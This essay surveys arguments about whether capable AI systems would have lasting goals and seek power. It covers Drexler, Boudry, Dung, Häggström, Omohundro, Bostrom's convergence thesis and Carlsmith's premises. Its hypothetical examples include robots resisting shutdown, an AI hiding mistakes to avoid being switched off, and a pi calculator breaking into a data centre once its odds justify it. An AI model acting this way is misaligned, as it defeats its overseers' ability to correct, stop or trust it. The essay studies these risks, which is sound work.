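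Pinker and LeCun mostly argue that a machine need not want power. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, goes further and argues that a highly capable machine need not have lasting goals of its own. His *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025) compares what evolution selects with what AI developers select. Evolution selects whole organisms, which pass on their genes only if they survive long enough to reproduce. AI developers select parameters (the numbers inside a model) that reduce errors on training tasks, along with designs and training methods that produce useful systems. They never score a model on its own survival.

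He revised and renamed the essay in January 2026. The new version, *The Resource Frame*, keeps his list of things that organisms need and AI systems can do without:

| | Organisms | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | A species dies out without it | People can build and copy them |
| Self-modification | Needed for growth, healing and learning | People can update them from outside |
| Continuity | Death ends an organism's part in evolution | People can start them when needed |
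| Acting unprompted | Needed for survival | They can respond without starting anything |

Drexler uses the term "responsive agency" to describe how current systems apply their intelligence when someone gives them a task or a role. Even learning from experience doesn't require a lasting self, because many copies of a system can pool what they encounter in a shared update, which preserves the knowledge after the individual copies are gone.

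Boudry's Human Progress essay gives the example of a chess program, which "wants" to win only within one game and doesn't resist when someone unplugs it a move before checkmate. Boudry thinks designers should make all AI goals conditional and temporary, so that a system pursues them only while it is running and always subject to further instructions. He also suggests setting the system's reward to zero if it resists shutdown in any way.

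This is a better answer to Russell than the one about horns. The coffee robot protects itself because being switched off counts as a failure. Suppose it scores 1 for delivering the coffee and also 1 if the human switches it off on the way. If the human would do so with probability p, leaving the human alone now scores (1 − p) × 1 + p × 1 = 1, the same as pressing the button, so even a tiny penalty for pressing it is enough to make the robot leave the human alone. But if shutdown scores less than coffee, the robot again has some reason to prevent it, and if shutdown scores more, the robot does best by getting itself switched off.

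Boudry's no-resistance rule has the same gap as LeCun's safeguards, because somebody must define resistance. A robot that hides a mistake so that nobody thinks of switching it off hasn't resisted shutdown in any obvious sense. The chess program is also a weak test, because it has no representation of the plug and no move that would stop anyone from pulling it. Its lack of resistance is therefore as much evidence about its abilities as about its goals.

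Drexler accepts that Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, the claim that most final goals make things like survival and resources useful, is correct when its conditions hold. But he argues that it applies only to systems that act on final goals, and that many writers forget this and apply it to anything sufficiently intelligent. Estep similarly thinks current language models have no final goal, only a constantly changing set of goals supplied by different users' requests.

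On this view, self-preservation could still come from human writing. Language models learn from text by and about people who value their lives and seek power, and Drexler grants that the models can reproduce those patterns when the context calls for them. He expects learned patterns to be easier to change than drives that organise a whole creature. Boudry regards tests in which models appear to fight for survival as role play, but he still thinks this is reason enough not to give today's agents free access to anyone's email or bank account. A customer loses the money even if the agent that emptied the account was only playing a thief. Whether the behaviour is role play or a real drive matters more for how developers might fix it.

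### Domestic animals and feral ones

Drexler compares AI development to breeding dogs and cattle, as does Boudry in *What Does AI Want?*. Boudry had developed the comparison with the philosopher Simon Friederich in a journal article, whose abstract appears in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026). They were replying to Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher who argues that competition will expose AI systems to natural selection and make them selfish. Boudry and Friederich answer that humans decide which systems get copied and can choose obedient ones. But they agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent systems which escaped and reproduced without supervision could be gravely dangerous.

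In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that breeding can go wrong even while humans control it. People can judge complex AI systems only by their outward behaviour, which makes rare, catastrophic failures hard to find by testing. Boudry responds that animal breeders managed for thousands of years without knowing any genetics.

That reply addresses the complaint about opacity, but the two kinds of breeding also differ in what they select for. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, the Hungarian institute where Szathmáry works, explains that breeders have selected animals for traits that don't affect people's control over their reproduction. AI developers select for cognitive capacity, which may weaken control. Giving more milk doesn't make a cow better at opening gates, but a model that is better at finding flaws in software may well be better at getting out of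 the software that confines it. The breeders' long record of success is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, though this doesn't show that the model would want to get out.

### What people choose to build

In *The Resource Frame*, Drexler says his opponents must show that every sufficiently capable AI becomes a dangerous agent, while he needs to show only that some safe way of organising capable systems exists. He proposes that some AI systems draw up plans, people choose between the plans, other systems carry out tasks with limited authority and resources, and still others check the results.

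If capable AI can exist without dangerous goals, disaster isn't inevitable, but that doesn't show that safety is likely. One dangerous AI that others can't contain is enough to create a serious risk, even if other capable AIs are safe. Drexler himself lists ways this could happen, including training by reward over long interactions, designs that maintain goals over time, and companies' pursuit of profit. He describes these as risks that depend on particular choices, and doesn't claim that anyone has ruled them out.

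People have obvious reasons to make some of those choices, since an assistant that can work towards a result for days is more useful than one that needs a new instruction at every step. To work that way, it has to keep a goal in some form. A reader of Boudry's essay objected that AI systems had recently been mere chatbots, and that the length of the tasks agents can handle now doubles about every seven months. Keeping a goal for the length of a task is far from having a permanent one, but shutdown would still get in an agent's way during a week-long task unless its designers have dealt with that.

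LeCun's later proposals also give machines goals. He now wants developers to hardwire AI systems so that they can act only to complete objectives people give them, within guardrails that include submission to humans and empathy. TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun* quotes him calling these the AI equivalent of instincts or drives. *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment* explains that the autonomous agent in his design ultimately aims to minimise an "intrinsic cost" over the long run. Its designers could build in drives such as keeping its energy supply full. Such a machine would have a lasting goal and a built-in reason to look after itself, so its safety would depend on the guardrails.

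Estep raises a different concern, that machines may gain control even if they don't want it. The companies that run AI systems already protect them from attack, improve them, and acquire money, chips and energy for them. These are largely the things Bostrom expected a capable machine to seek for itself. Estep argues that by pursuing them on the machines' behalf, people may gradually hand over control of important decisions, though he doesn't show that they will hand it over completely.

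## The view that greater intelligence leads to better goals

The warning about paperclip machines and the reassurance about harmless ones both depend on the assumption that a machine can become more intelligent without its final goals improving. Many people find that hard to believe. They think education makes people less cruel, and they point out that a machine able to deceive all of humanity would have to understand human morality extremely well. They would find it odd if the machine never used that understanding to consider whether paperclips were worth making.

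The most ambitious version of this view has three premises:

1. There are moral truths, which hold whatever anyone thinks about them (moral realism).
2. A sufficiently intelligent agent would discover them.
3. Grasping a moral truth motivates an agent to act on it.

If all three are true, a sufficiently intelligent agent would want to act morally, at least to some extent. Motivational internalism is the claim that moral judgements motivate by themselves. According to internalists, a woman who sincerely judges that she ought to return a lost wallet already has some motivation to return it. Externalists think she could make that judgement and have no motivation to return the wallet, because the motivation comes from a separate desire to do what is right.

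The argument needs both claims, and each has many supporters. Dung cites a 2020 survey of professional philosophers in which 65% of the specialists in metaethics, the study of the nature of morality, accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 41% towards internalism. If the same people answered both questions, between 7% and 41% of them accept both views. The share would be about 27% if the two views were unrelated, but Dung thinks realists are especially likely to be externalists, which would make it lower.

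### Would a clever machine find the moral truths?

People who think greater intelligence leads to better goals often use Derek Parfit's example of a man who doesn't care about pain he will feel on future Tuesdays. They say anyone who thought about it clearly would see that the day of the week makes no difference to how bad agony is. They argue that a mind far beyond any human's should see just as easily that happiness is worth pursuing and paperclips aren't.

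Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, compares morality with mathematics, where a human, an alien and an AI will all get the same result if they prove a theorem correctly. If moral truths are real in the same sense, she sees a decent chance that people and AI systems will come to agree about them. She doesn't claim more because it is still an open question what the moral truths are and how anyone discovers them.

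One weakness in the comparison with mathematics is that a machine with false moral beliefs may never observe any evidence of its mistake. If it gets its sums wrong, the roof of a factory it builds will fall in, so it has a reason to correct them. False moral beliefs need not stop it from building a sound factory.

Parfit's man also doesn't make the kind of mistake that better reasoning usually fixes. His beliefs are true, and his preferences don't contradict one another. If he is irrational, it is because he cares about the wrong things. A moral realist can answer that reasoning also sometimes lets people see directly that something is worth wanting. Perhaps, but reasoning in that sense is much more than skill at prediction and planning, and the machine's developers may have given it only that skill.

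A machine could also learn morality indirectly. If people would resist its plans, it has to predict what they'll do, which depends partly on their moral beliefs, so it must understand morality to predict them well. If understanding morality also motivates it to act morally, a machine clever enough to conquer humanity would no longer want to.

This would seriously restrict Bostrom's thesis. Bostrom says that a superb planner might lack whatever ability it takes to understand moral facts. That is easy to accept for a machine that counts sand on an empty beach, but harder for one that has to outmanoeuvre billions of people who constantly argue about right and wrong. The restriction would rule out most combinations of high intelligence with goals that hurt people, which are the combinations that matter here. A few would remain possible, because the machine wouldn't need to predict people if its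 harm were too subtle for them to notice, if they noticed too late, or if it were so powerful that their reactions made no difference.

Predicting people requires knowing their moral beliefs, which may be false. To predict how a Roman senator would vote on slavery, a machine would need to know what the senator thought of slavery, but not whether slavery was wrong. An anthropologist can likewise predict which foods a community will refuse without coming to share its aversion to them.

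### Would knowing them change what it wants?

Dung grants that a superintelligence would be the best moral philosopher in history. His main point is that the orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from final goals, not from skill at moral reasoning. A machine that wants only paperclips could know everything it morally ought to do and still have no reason to do it. That knowledge would not normally give it a motive to change its goal either.

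He makes this point against the philosopher Peter Railton, among others. Railton suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to morally relevant facts depend on each other. He draws partly on studies of psychopaths, who often have cognitive deficits. If Railton is right, it would be hard to remove a capable system's moral sensitivity without damaging its other abilities. Dung notes that the orthogonality thesis would then still be true as stated, but a dangerous superintelligence would be unlikely.

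If "responding" means only recognising that a child is drowning, the distinction between reasoning and goals answers Railton, because, as Dung argues, a machine could recognise this and do nothing. But if responding includes caring about the child, Railton's hypothesis does connect intelligence with goals, and only evidence can settle whether it is true. Studies of psychopaths are weak evidence about machines, which learn very differently from people.

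An obvious objection to Dung is that people reflect on their goals and change them. He replies that a human's real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which people don't give up on reflection. This is not very convincing, since people go on hunger strike for causes they came to believe in. His better reply is that many AI systems get their goals in training, through a process separate from their reasoning, and human development may not work like that. Intelligence and goals could therefore be independent in machines even if they are linked in people.

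Dung says these problems remain even if we accept, for the sake of argument, the strongest version of internalism, in which moral judgement always brings motivation with it. Many internalists hold only a conditional version, in which a moral judgement motivates people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a machine might be neither.

An amoralist understands moral theory very well and is completely indifferent to it. An example would be a professor of ethics who publishes excellent papers and gives sound advice, but never feels any inclination to follow it. Strong internalists usually accept that there could be such a person, but deny that the professor sincerely judges, for example, that lying is wrong. On one account, the professor uses "wrong" as if in inverted commas, to mean roughly what other people call wrong.

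The same goes for a superintelligence that says killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips. Strong internalism is compatible with this outcome. It implies only that the machine wasn't making a genuine moral judgement, which, as Dung remarks, is no comfort.

A machine wouldn't need to be capable of genuine moral judgement to overpower humanity, though a realist could insist that it isn't superintelligent without that capability. Dung says that critics of the thesis need to show instead that having or learning certain abilities requires having particular final goals.

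### Would a moral machine be safe for people?

Häggström, who is sceptical of the three premises, calls their combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He admits that, if true, it would undermine some of his own reasoning. He had told Lindenfors that an agent which gave up paperclips for a better goal was never a pure paperclip maximiser. He was assuming that a superintelligent agent can have a stable goal of that kind, and the premises imply that it can't.

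Even then, people might not survive if the true morality is to maximise pleasure. Häggström cites Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which discusses "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible per kilogram. Human brains are poorly arranged for this, so a perfectly moral machine would have reason to replace them. Bostrom suggests a compromise that would turn almost the whole accessible universe into hedonium but leave the Milky Way for people.

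Sekatskaya expects a milder conflict, in which an AI that discovered its instructions contradicted the true morality would have a duty to disobey them. Perhaps nobody should try to stop a machine from doing what is really best, but anyone who argues this accepts that better goals could still be extremely dangerous to the people living at the time.

Häggström thinks uncertainty about the premises should lower estimates of the risk from AI, but not to zero. Suppose someone gives each premise a 60% chance of being true, given the ones before it. The chance that all three are true is then 0.6³, or about 22%. Suppose this person also thinks a moral machine would be perfectly safe, and otherwise puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%, which is close to Häggström's own figure for the next hundred years. Their estimate then falls to 0.78 × 10%, or about 8%.

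Häggström credits Armstrong with an intermediate suggestion, that a self-revising AI's goals might settle at one of several stopping points, depending on where they began. Developers would then have to find out which stopping points are good for people and start the AI close enough to one of them. Greater intelligence would change the AI's goals, but whether it improved them would depend on where the developers started it.

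### Two senses of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, attack the usual argument for AI risk without relying explicitly on moral realism. They summarise that argument as follows:

- Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
- Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
- Therefore superintelligent AI could destroy humanity.

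They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each, so the conclusion doesn't follow. In the premise about control, it means general intelligence, the kind humans have but much more of it. In the premise about goals, it means instrumental intelligence, which is roughly Bostrom's narrow sense of the word.

Müller and Cannon then try using the same meaning of "intelligence" throughout. If it means general intelligence, they find the claim about goals implausible. People can reflect on their goals, and someone brought up to count grains of sand might come to see that this wastes their life. A machine that outdoes people at nearly everything should be able to see it too.

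Müller and Cannon doubt the claim about control if intelligence is understood as instrumental. Chess programs are already superhuman, but they pose no threat because they deal only with the board. To become dangerous, a program would have to take into account things outside the game, such as its need for electricity or the possibility of bribing its opponent. Müller and Cannon compare this with the difference between a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, and a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war.

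They give the example of a vastly improved Go program that works out that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. Yet it never has the thought that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, or that some things matter more than Go. They ask why a program that can look so far beyond the game would stop there, and they find the line between these thoughts arbitrary.

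Häggström replies that "arrive at" is ambiguous. A superintelligent Go player could certainly consider the sentence "Killing all humans is bad, other things being equal", but it would not necessarily conclude that the sentence is true. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", and the number of wins is among the things held equal, the sentence is false, and greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to accept false claims.

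That isn't what anyone else means by "bad", so he also tries definitions that don't depend on the program's goal, such as breaking the Ten Commandments or reducing the world's balance of pleasure over suffering. The program could agree that killing everyone would be bad in either sense and still not care. Only something like the three moral premises would make it care. He concludes that the risk argument needs only instrumental intelligence, since he can't think of any part of intelligence that wouldn't serve some goal.

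Häggström is right that the line isn't arbitrary. A program with the goal of winning can use the prediction "I can't win if someone turns me off", but "Some things matter more than Go" doesn't predict anything about how to win. For the planner described earlier, looking beyond the board improves the forecasts, P, but does not supply a new scoring function, U.

The argument can also do without the word "intelligence". *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) comes close to this: that paper speaks of a very capable system, good at means-ends reasoning, whose training doesn't guarantee any particular final goal. With "capability" used in the same sense throughout, the argument becomes:

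- People may build AI systems that surpass them at the tasks by which anyone gains and keeps control, such as persuasion and breaking into computers.
- Surpassing people at those tasks does not guarantee goals that are safe for people.
- Therefore people may build a system that is able to take control and whose goals are not safe for them.

This argument uses its terms consistently, but it concludes only that the outcome it describes is possible and gives no idea how likely it is. Müller and Cannon could accept most of it, since they grant that highly capable instrumental AI might cause very great damage if people designed or used it badly. They can still reply that humans, the only known agents with such broad abilities, do revise their goals. This is a reason to think that machines might too, though reflection has also led humans to some terrible goals.

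### Knowledge and values that develop together

Other versions of the hopeful view do not rely on moral truths. Francis Heylighen's *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* starts from the fact that living things have to keep themselves alive. A bacterium changes direction when it senses less food than a moment ago. An animal spits out a bitter berry before the poison can kill it. In both cases, the same mechanism both detects something about the world and evaluates it. Heylighen concludes that "intelligence is inherently value-laden".

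He thinks this applies to machines because of the frame problem in AI, the difficulty of working out what is relevant without examining everything. A chess game with about 30 possible moves at each turn and 60 turns can go in 30⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, different ways, more than there are particles in the universe. The real world offers far more possibilities. An agent that built a neutral picture of the world before applying its goal would never finish. It needs values from the start to decide what deserves attention.

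This is the kind of argument Dung asked for, because it makes values necessary for ability. But a sense of relevance needn't be a moral sense. Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, describes how successors of the Go program AlphaGo discovered new strategies by playing against themselves. They did this without examining every possible game or needing human values, because winning and losing taught them which moves were worth considering. A burglar also notices what is relevant to a break-in, such as an open window.

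Heylighen could answer that Go is a small, closed world, and that a machine acting in the real world can't learn everything from wins and losses, so it has to adopt people's sense of what matters. That is plausible for today's language models, but it doesn't show that every capable machine must learn this way.

Evolution might also favour cooperation. Sekatskaya suggests that intelligent social beings may independently arrive at similar norms, much as sharks and dolphins both evolved streamlined bodies. A group whose members were free to kill one another would probably die out, so most surviving groups forbid it. But such a rule may protect only members of the group. Armies, for example, follow it while killing outsiders. She also says that cooperation must remain mutually beneficial, which it might not be for a machine that no longer needed people.

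Sekatskaya asks why a machine able to rewrite itself wouldn't delete its moral sense. She answers with a thought experiment about a "Psychopathy Pill" that would stop people from caring about babies. Decent people would refuse it, even for a reward. An AI that truly identified with its values would refuse the digital equivalent, although Sekatskaya doubts that developers can produce such an AI by threatening to modify it.

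People's refusal of the pill is a good reason to think that kind values could last, but it is not evidence that intelligence produces them. People refuse because they already care about babies, just as the paperclip maximiser refuses a new goal because it already cares about paperclips. Greater intelligence would help both see what they would lose by changing.

### Knowing what people value and acting on it

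Language models are the best case for the hopeful view, because they learn about values from the same human writing as everything else. Heylighen gives the example of a model completing the sentence "Killing innocent people is". It will probably add something like "morally wrong", since people usually write about killing that way. He puts the probability at zero that a model asked to design the most productive paperclip factory possible would suggest using human flesh, even if it had the information to do so.

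He also cites research suggesting that language models get better at moral reasoning as their general reasoning improves. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) reports a similar test, in which a chatbot was told to imagine that its sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give all living humans tumours to speed up the research. The chatbot refused and gave the correct moral reasons.

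These examples are good evidence that such systems understand what people want, but much weaker evidence that they care. A machine that understood morality but was indifferent to it would give the same answers if it wanted people to trust it. Suppose a well-meaning system would refuse the cancer plan 99% of the time and an indifferent but cautious one 98% of the time. A refusal would then multiply the odds that the system was well-meaning by 99/98. Someone who had thought the two equally likely would become 50.3% confident that the system was well-meaning.

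Lu makes a related distinction between producing moral judgements, working out moral principles for oneself, and intending to act on them. Current language models produce moral judgements, but Lu denies that this amounts to moral reasoning. Lu also denies that models show moral intentions when they refuse harmful requests under rules imposed by developers. These requirements may be too strict for questions of safety. Most people also got their morals from others, and a rule against murder that came from developers is good enough if the system reliably follows it.

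Knowledge and action are more closely connected in a language model than in the imaginary paperclip maximiser. When a chatbot refuses to explain how to build a bomb, the refusal is itself an action. An agent built on a language model also chooses its actions by generating text, so what it learned about how decent people behave can influence what it does. The paperclip maximiser uses its moral knowledge only for predictions that help it make paperclips, but a language model doesn't have to be built that way.

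Human writing also describes bad behaviour. Heylighen thinks training texts are highly unlikely to include criminal plans, but crime novels and court records describe such plans. A model that can continue any kind of text must be able to continue a blackmailer's letter. Heylighen accepts that models need guardrails, meaning extra training to refuse requests for things like bombs and blackmail notes. That training would be unnecessary if learning language were enough to make a model good.

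He also accepts that the values could change. He describes models as having "acquired preferences" and warns that forcing a model to maximise one measure would encourage it to exploit loopholes.

If a model learns both its skills and its decency from human writing, the two may improve together without either causing the other, as in the earlier example of the two workshops. If the model then gains more skill in another way, such as through rewards for finishing tasks, it need not become more decent. That training might even make it less decent without reducing its knowledge of what people value. A badly behaved agent could still use that knowledge to predict what people would object to and hide it from them.

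## The view that most goals give capable agents reasons to seek power

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that even a machine whose only goal is to win at chess might be harmful. He thinks sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them.

Omohundro explained the idea in a March 2008 talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), using the example of a robot that values only winning chess games. Like Russell's coffee robot, it has a reason to stop people from switching it off. It could also copy itself onto other machines so that it could keep playing if one were lost. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro adds that money would let the robot buy chess books and hire tutors. It could get the money by robbing a bank, and nothing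 in its goal counts against doing so. He compares such a robot to a human sociopath fixated on chess.

*The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) reduces each drive to a single conditional. For resources, it is roughly that if your goal is to play good chess, and more resources would help you play better, you should try to get more. This assumes that the agent cares only about chess, but not that it is ambitious or aggressive. An agent that also values honesty still has a reason to want a bank's money, but it has a stronger reason not to steal it.

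Omohundro recommends giving AI systems cooperative goals and backing these with laws, as human societies do. He has less faith in narrow prohibitions. For example, a robot given an aversion to changing its own code might build a separate program to do the improved calculations.

### Bostrom's five goals

Bostrom adopted the idea but not the word "drive", which suggests an urge like hunger. His instrumental convergence thesis is that certain instrumental goals would improve an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discusses five such goals and describes exceptions to each.

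**Self-preservation.** An agent whose goal extends into the future can usually do more to achieve it if it survives, so it has a reason to survive even if it places no value on its own existence. However, software that can easily copy itself has little reason to protect any particular copy, as long as something else keeps pursuing the same goal.

Bostrom thinks that keeping its final goals is, in a sense, more fundamental to an agent than survival. If another paperclip-making program replaces the current one, paperclips will still be made, but production will stop if the current program survives and acquires a new goal. Exceptions include the bargaining agents described earlier, which gain by visibly changing their goals. An agent might also want to become compassionate, or might delete part of a complicated goal because storing it uses more resources than it is worth. Omohundro suggests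 that a bankrupt system might accept payment to start promoting a marketer's products. People change their final goals too. For example, someone who isn't fond of children may decide to have one, expecting to love the child for its own sake.

**Becoming more intelligent.** Better reasoning and information usually lead to better decisions. Suppose $100 is in one of two identical boxes and an agent may open only one. Guessing yields $50 on average and knowing the right box yields $100, so the information is worth $50. In standard models, information never has negative value because an agent can ignore it, but acquiring real information takes time and effort. An agent with a reliable adviser may not need to know much itself, and an agent's need for intelligence can also fall over time. Bostrom gives the example of the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself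 permanently and then digests part of its brain.

Omohundro expects self-improving systems to remove all their inconsistencies if doing so takes few resources, since an opponent could exploit any of them. Bostrom disagrees, arguing that an agent that doesn't expect to meet a clever bookmaker loses little by having some inconsistent beliefs. The legal scholar Peter Salib, whose argument Bales and colleagues summarise, raises a more serious doubt. An AI may be unable to control the goals of its improved successor, and if so, improving itself would put its current goals at risk.

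An agent with better technology can get more of what it wants from the same materials and energy. But developing the technology and learning to use it takes resources, and the technology may serve somebody else's goals. Bostrom says handloom weavers may have had good reasons to oppose mechanised looms, which threatened to make their skills worthless. Even a superintelligence without rivals might avoid inventing something that could help rebels.

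Even an agent with a modest goal can have reason to acquire more resources. Bostrom's example is an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use more resources to check the count repeatedly. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but an expected utility maximiser will continue as long as checking has no downside and the agent has nothing better to do. An agent content to be 99.9% sure would stop early. Bostrom makes exceptions for agents that would find resources hard to acquire and for agents whose rivals have already taken what there is.

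### Where capability comes in

All five goals could be useful to an agent that never pursues them, such as the chess program that has no information about its plug. Bostrom says that, other things being equal, a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise reasons to pursue these goals.

A more capable agent also has more ways to act on these reasons, and needs less effort to gain resources. Bostrom's extreme case is a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from whatever matter it finds. An agent able to make one could gradually colonise a large part of the universe with a single successful launch. Even resources of marginal use would then be worth having, because gaining them would take so little effort.

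The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a human example in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report he wrote at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Few people devote their lives to starting a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. People want the money in both cases, but starting a company is a much harder way to get it.

Bostrom's example of an AI that wants only to calculate digits of pi shows how these effects combine. Suppose it wants as many digits as possible within ten years, starts with one computer, and gets a billion digits a year from each computer it uses. (Real calculations of pi slow down as they go, but that makes no difference to the point.) It might have three plans:

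- It can calculate on its own computer for ten years, which yields 10 billion digits.
- It can do paid work for people in the first year, then rent computers for the other nine.
- It can break into a data centre and use 100 computers for ten years, which would yield 1,000 billion digits. If the break-in fails, the owners switch the AI off and it gets none.

A weak version of the AI knows how to run the calculation and nothing else. A middling version can earn enough to rent 10 computers and has a 5% chance of taking the data centre. A very able version can earn enough to rent 50 and has a 99% chance. The expected results, in billions of digits, are:

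| | Calculate | Work, then rent | Break in | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 10 | Doesn't know how | Doesn't know how | Calculate |
| Middling | 10 | 90 | 50 | Work, then rent |
| Very able | 10 | 450 | 990 | Break in |

The AI has the same goal in every row. The weak AI doesn't resist being switched off because it doesn't know that it can be. The middling one does its work well and cooperates, so its operators might well conclude that it is trustworthy. Bostrom warns against that inference, writing that such an agent's "behavior would instantly take a sinister turn" once it expected to get more digits by destroying humanity than by cooperating.

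The example also shows that greater ability makes honest work more productive as well as making the break-in easier. If p is the chance that the break-in succeeds and C is the number of digits, in billions, that honest work would yield, breaking in is better when p × 1,000 is greater than C. The middling AI therefore needs a chance above 9%, while the very able one needs a chance above 45%, because honest work would yield it more digits. Greater ability leads to a break-in only if the chance of success rises enough to outweigh the larger yield from honest work.

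### Why the two theses fit together

The convergence thesis is about means rather than final goals, so it is compatible with the orthogonality thesis. The planner described earlier could afford only one building, and it would achieve more with money for ten, whichever goal it had. Bales and colleagues make the same point with an AI whose goal is to prove theorems. It could use money to hire research assistants or pay for computers.

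Greater capability can therefore make an agent more dangerous by changing what it does, even if capability has no effect on the agent's final goal.

Bostrom's warning depends on both theses. If only the convergence thesis were true, every superintelligence might seek power but have a final goal that led it to use that power kindly. If only the orthogonality thesis were true, a superintelligence might want only to calculate digits of pi and do so without interfering with anyone. If both are true, a machine can have a final goal that gives no weight to people and still have reasons to interfere with them because, as Bostrom notes, they might threaten its plans and their bodies are physical resources.

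The convergence thesis covers a wide range of final goals, but not all. A machine with the goal of doing nothing, for example, would have little use for money. Bales and colleagues report an objection by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel that safety depends on the goals future systems have. Developers' intentions and training methods will restrict those goals, so what is useful for most conceivable goals may not be useful for them. This is a good reason to study the likely goals of real systems, though many of the jobs people want AI to do, such as running a company, require money and influence.

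### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith turned the worry into an explicit argument about what will happen by 2070. The argument concerns systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. They make and carry out plans to achieve objectives. They also understand the world well enough to see what gaining power over people would do for them. The Go program AlphaGo makes plans but lacks this understanding, because it models only the board.

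Each premise assumes that the earlier ones are true:

| | By 2070 | Depends on instrumental convergence? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It will be possible and affordable to build such systems. | No |
| 2 | There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them. | No |
| 3 | Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to deploy. | Yes |
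| 4 | Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways, with a very large impact, such as more than $1 trillion of damage in total. | Yes |
| 5 | Some of this will grow until it permanently disempowers more or less all of humanity. | Not directly |
| 6 | That will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. | No |

Carlsmith gave each premise a rough probability, starting with about 65% for the first, and arrived at about 5% for the whole argument. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%.

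The third and fourth premises depend on instrumental convergence because misalignment doesn't always involve seeking power. Carlsmith imagines an AI that manages an electricity grid for two towns. A flaw in its objectives makes it supply only one of them during certain storms. People in the other town may suffer badly, but the engineers can fix the fault. The AI becomes far more dangerous if it breaks into other computers to improve its calculations, or stops the engineers from taking away its control of the grid.

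If most flawed objectives led only to the first kind of failure, developers could tolerate many mistakes. In Carlsmith's version of the convergence thesis, flawed objectives usually lead to the second kind as well, at least in systems that plan strategically to achieve them. Developers would then have to get the objectives nearly right or find another way to prevent power-seeking, which is why he thinks safe systems may be hard to build. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* disputes these two premises. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* treats the difficulty of removing such tendencies before deployment as a separate premise, which seems right, since a tendency that appears by default may still be easy to train away.

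The fifth premise depends mainly on how capable the systems are and how well people respond. Instrumental convergence is indirectly relevant, because a system that seeks power will work against attempts to contain it. Carlsmith contrasts this with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread.

Carlsmith treats convergence as an empirical claim that could be false. Training might produce a grid AI that plans cleverly to favour one town but never considers seizing anything. Such an AI would have to keep overlooking plans that it could recognise and that would serve its objective, which he finds "a delicate dance". He also takes seriously one version of the objection that machines didn't evolve. Evolution wasn't aimed at producing creatures that don't seek power, but developers can aim for this in AI, and it may not be very hard.

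Carlsmith's evidence from real systems was modest. OpenAI trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide and seek, rewarding the hiders for staying out of sight and the seekers for seeing them. Neither team got any reward for handling objects, but both learned to take control of the blocks and ramps. The hiders locked ramps they had no direct use for, because the seekers could use them to get over walls. This shows that training can produce resource-gathering that nobody rewarded. But the designers had no reason to discourage this behavior, so the experiment provides little evidence about how hard it would be to prevent.

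### When seeking power doesn't pay

Bostrom accepts that rivals of similar strength change the calculation. Suppose an equally able AI guards the data centre, and the very able pi calculator's chance of breaking in falls to 5%. Breaking in would now yield 50 billion digits on average, while honest work would still yield 450 billion, so the calculator goes back to work. An agent's advantage over everyone else therefore matters more than its ability alone, and an AI far beyond any human may still behave well among its equals. Bostrom says nobody yet fully understands how other superintelligences would affect an agent's reasons to seek power. Superintelligences could also cooperate with one another against people.

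Seeking power may also not be worthwhile if it takes too much time or other resources. In a later essay, Carlsmith gives the example of an AI that has ten minutes to finish a coding task. Extra computers might help in principle, but the AI may not have time to break into them. He expects many useful tasks to be too short to make large-scale power-seeking worthwhile. Others, such as managing a retirement portfolio, last for years.

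Cooperation may also be an AI's best way to achieve its goal. Bostrom thinks people might be able to arrange matters so that an AI whose goal is to calculate digits of pi would get the most digits by promoting human welfare. The arrangement would work only as long as the AI expected to get more digits by cooperating than by breaking it.

Carlsmith now thinks his earlier work was too vague about instrumental convergence, because having some reason to seek power is different from having sufficient reason. He compares an AI's choice to that of an employee who could try to steal $10 million from her company, with an even chance of getting away with it. Her decision depends on how much she wants the money, given that she would have to live abroad under a false name, how much she likes her present life, how strongly she objects to lying and stealing, and how much she fears getting caught.

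If an AI could take over the world very easily and in many different ways, most of these considerations would stop mattering. It would be unlikely to fail, and it could probably find a method that avoided whatever it objected to doing. Even a slight use for more power might then be enough reason to take over. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith argues that the classic warnings rely heavily on this assumption. He discusses Bostrom's example of an AI that is given the task of making at least one paperclip and takes over the world to make sure it has succeeded. Carlsmith thinks the example's silliness shows how easy Bostrom assumes a takeover would be.

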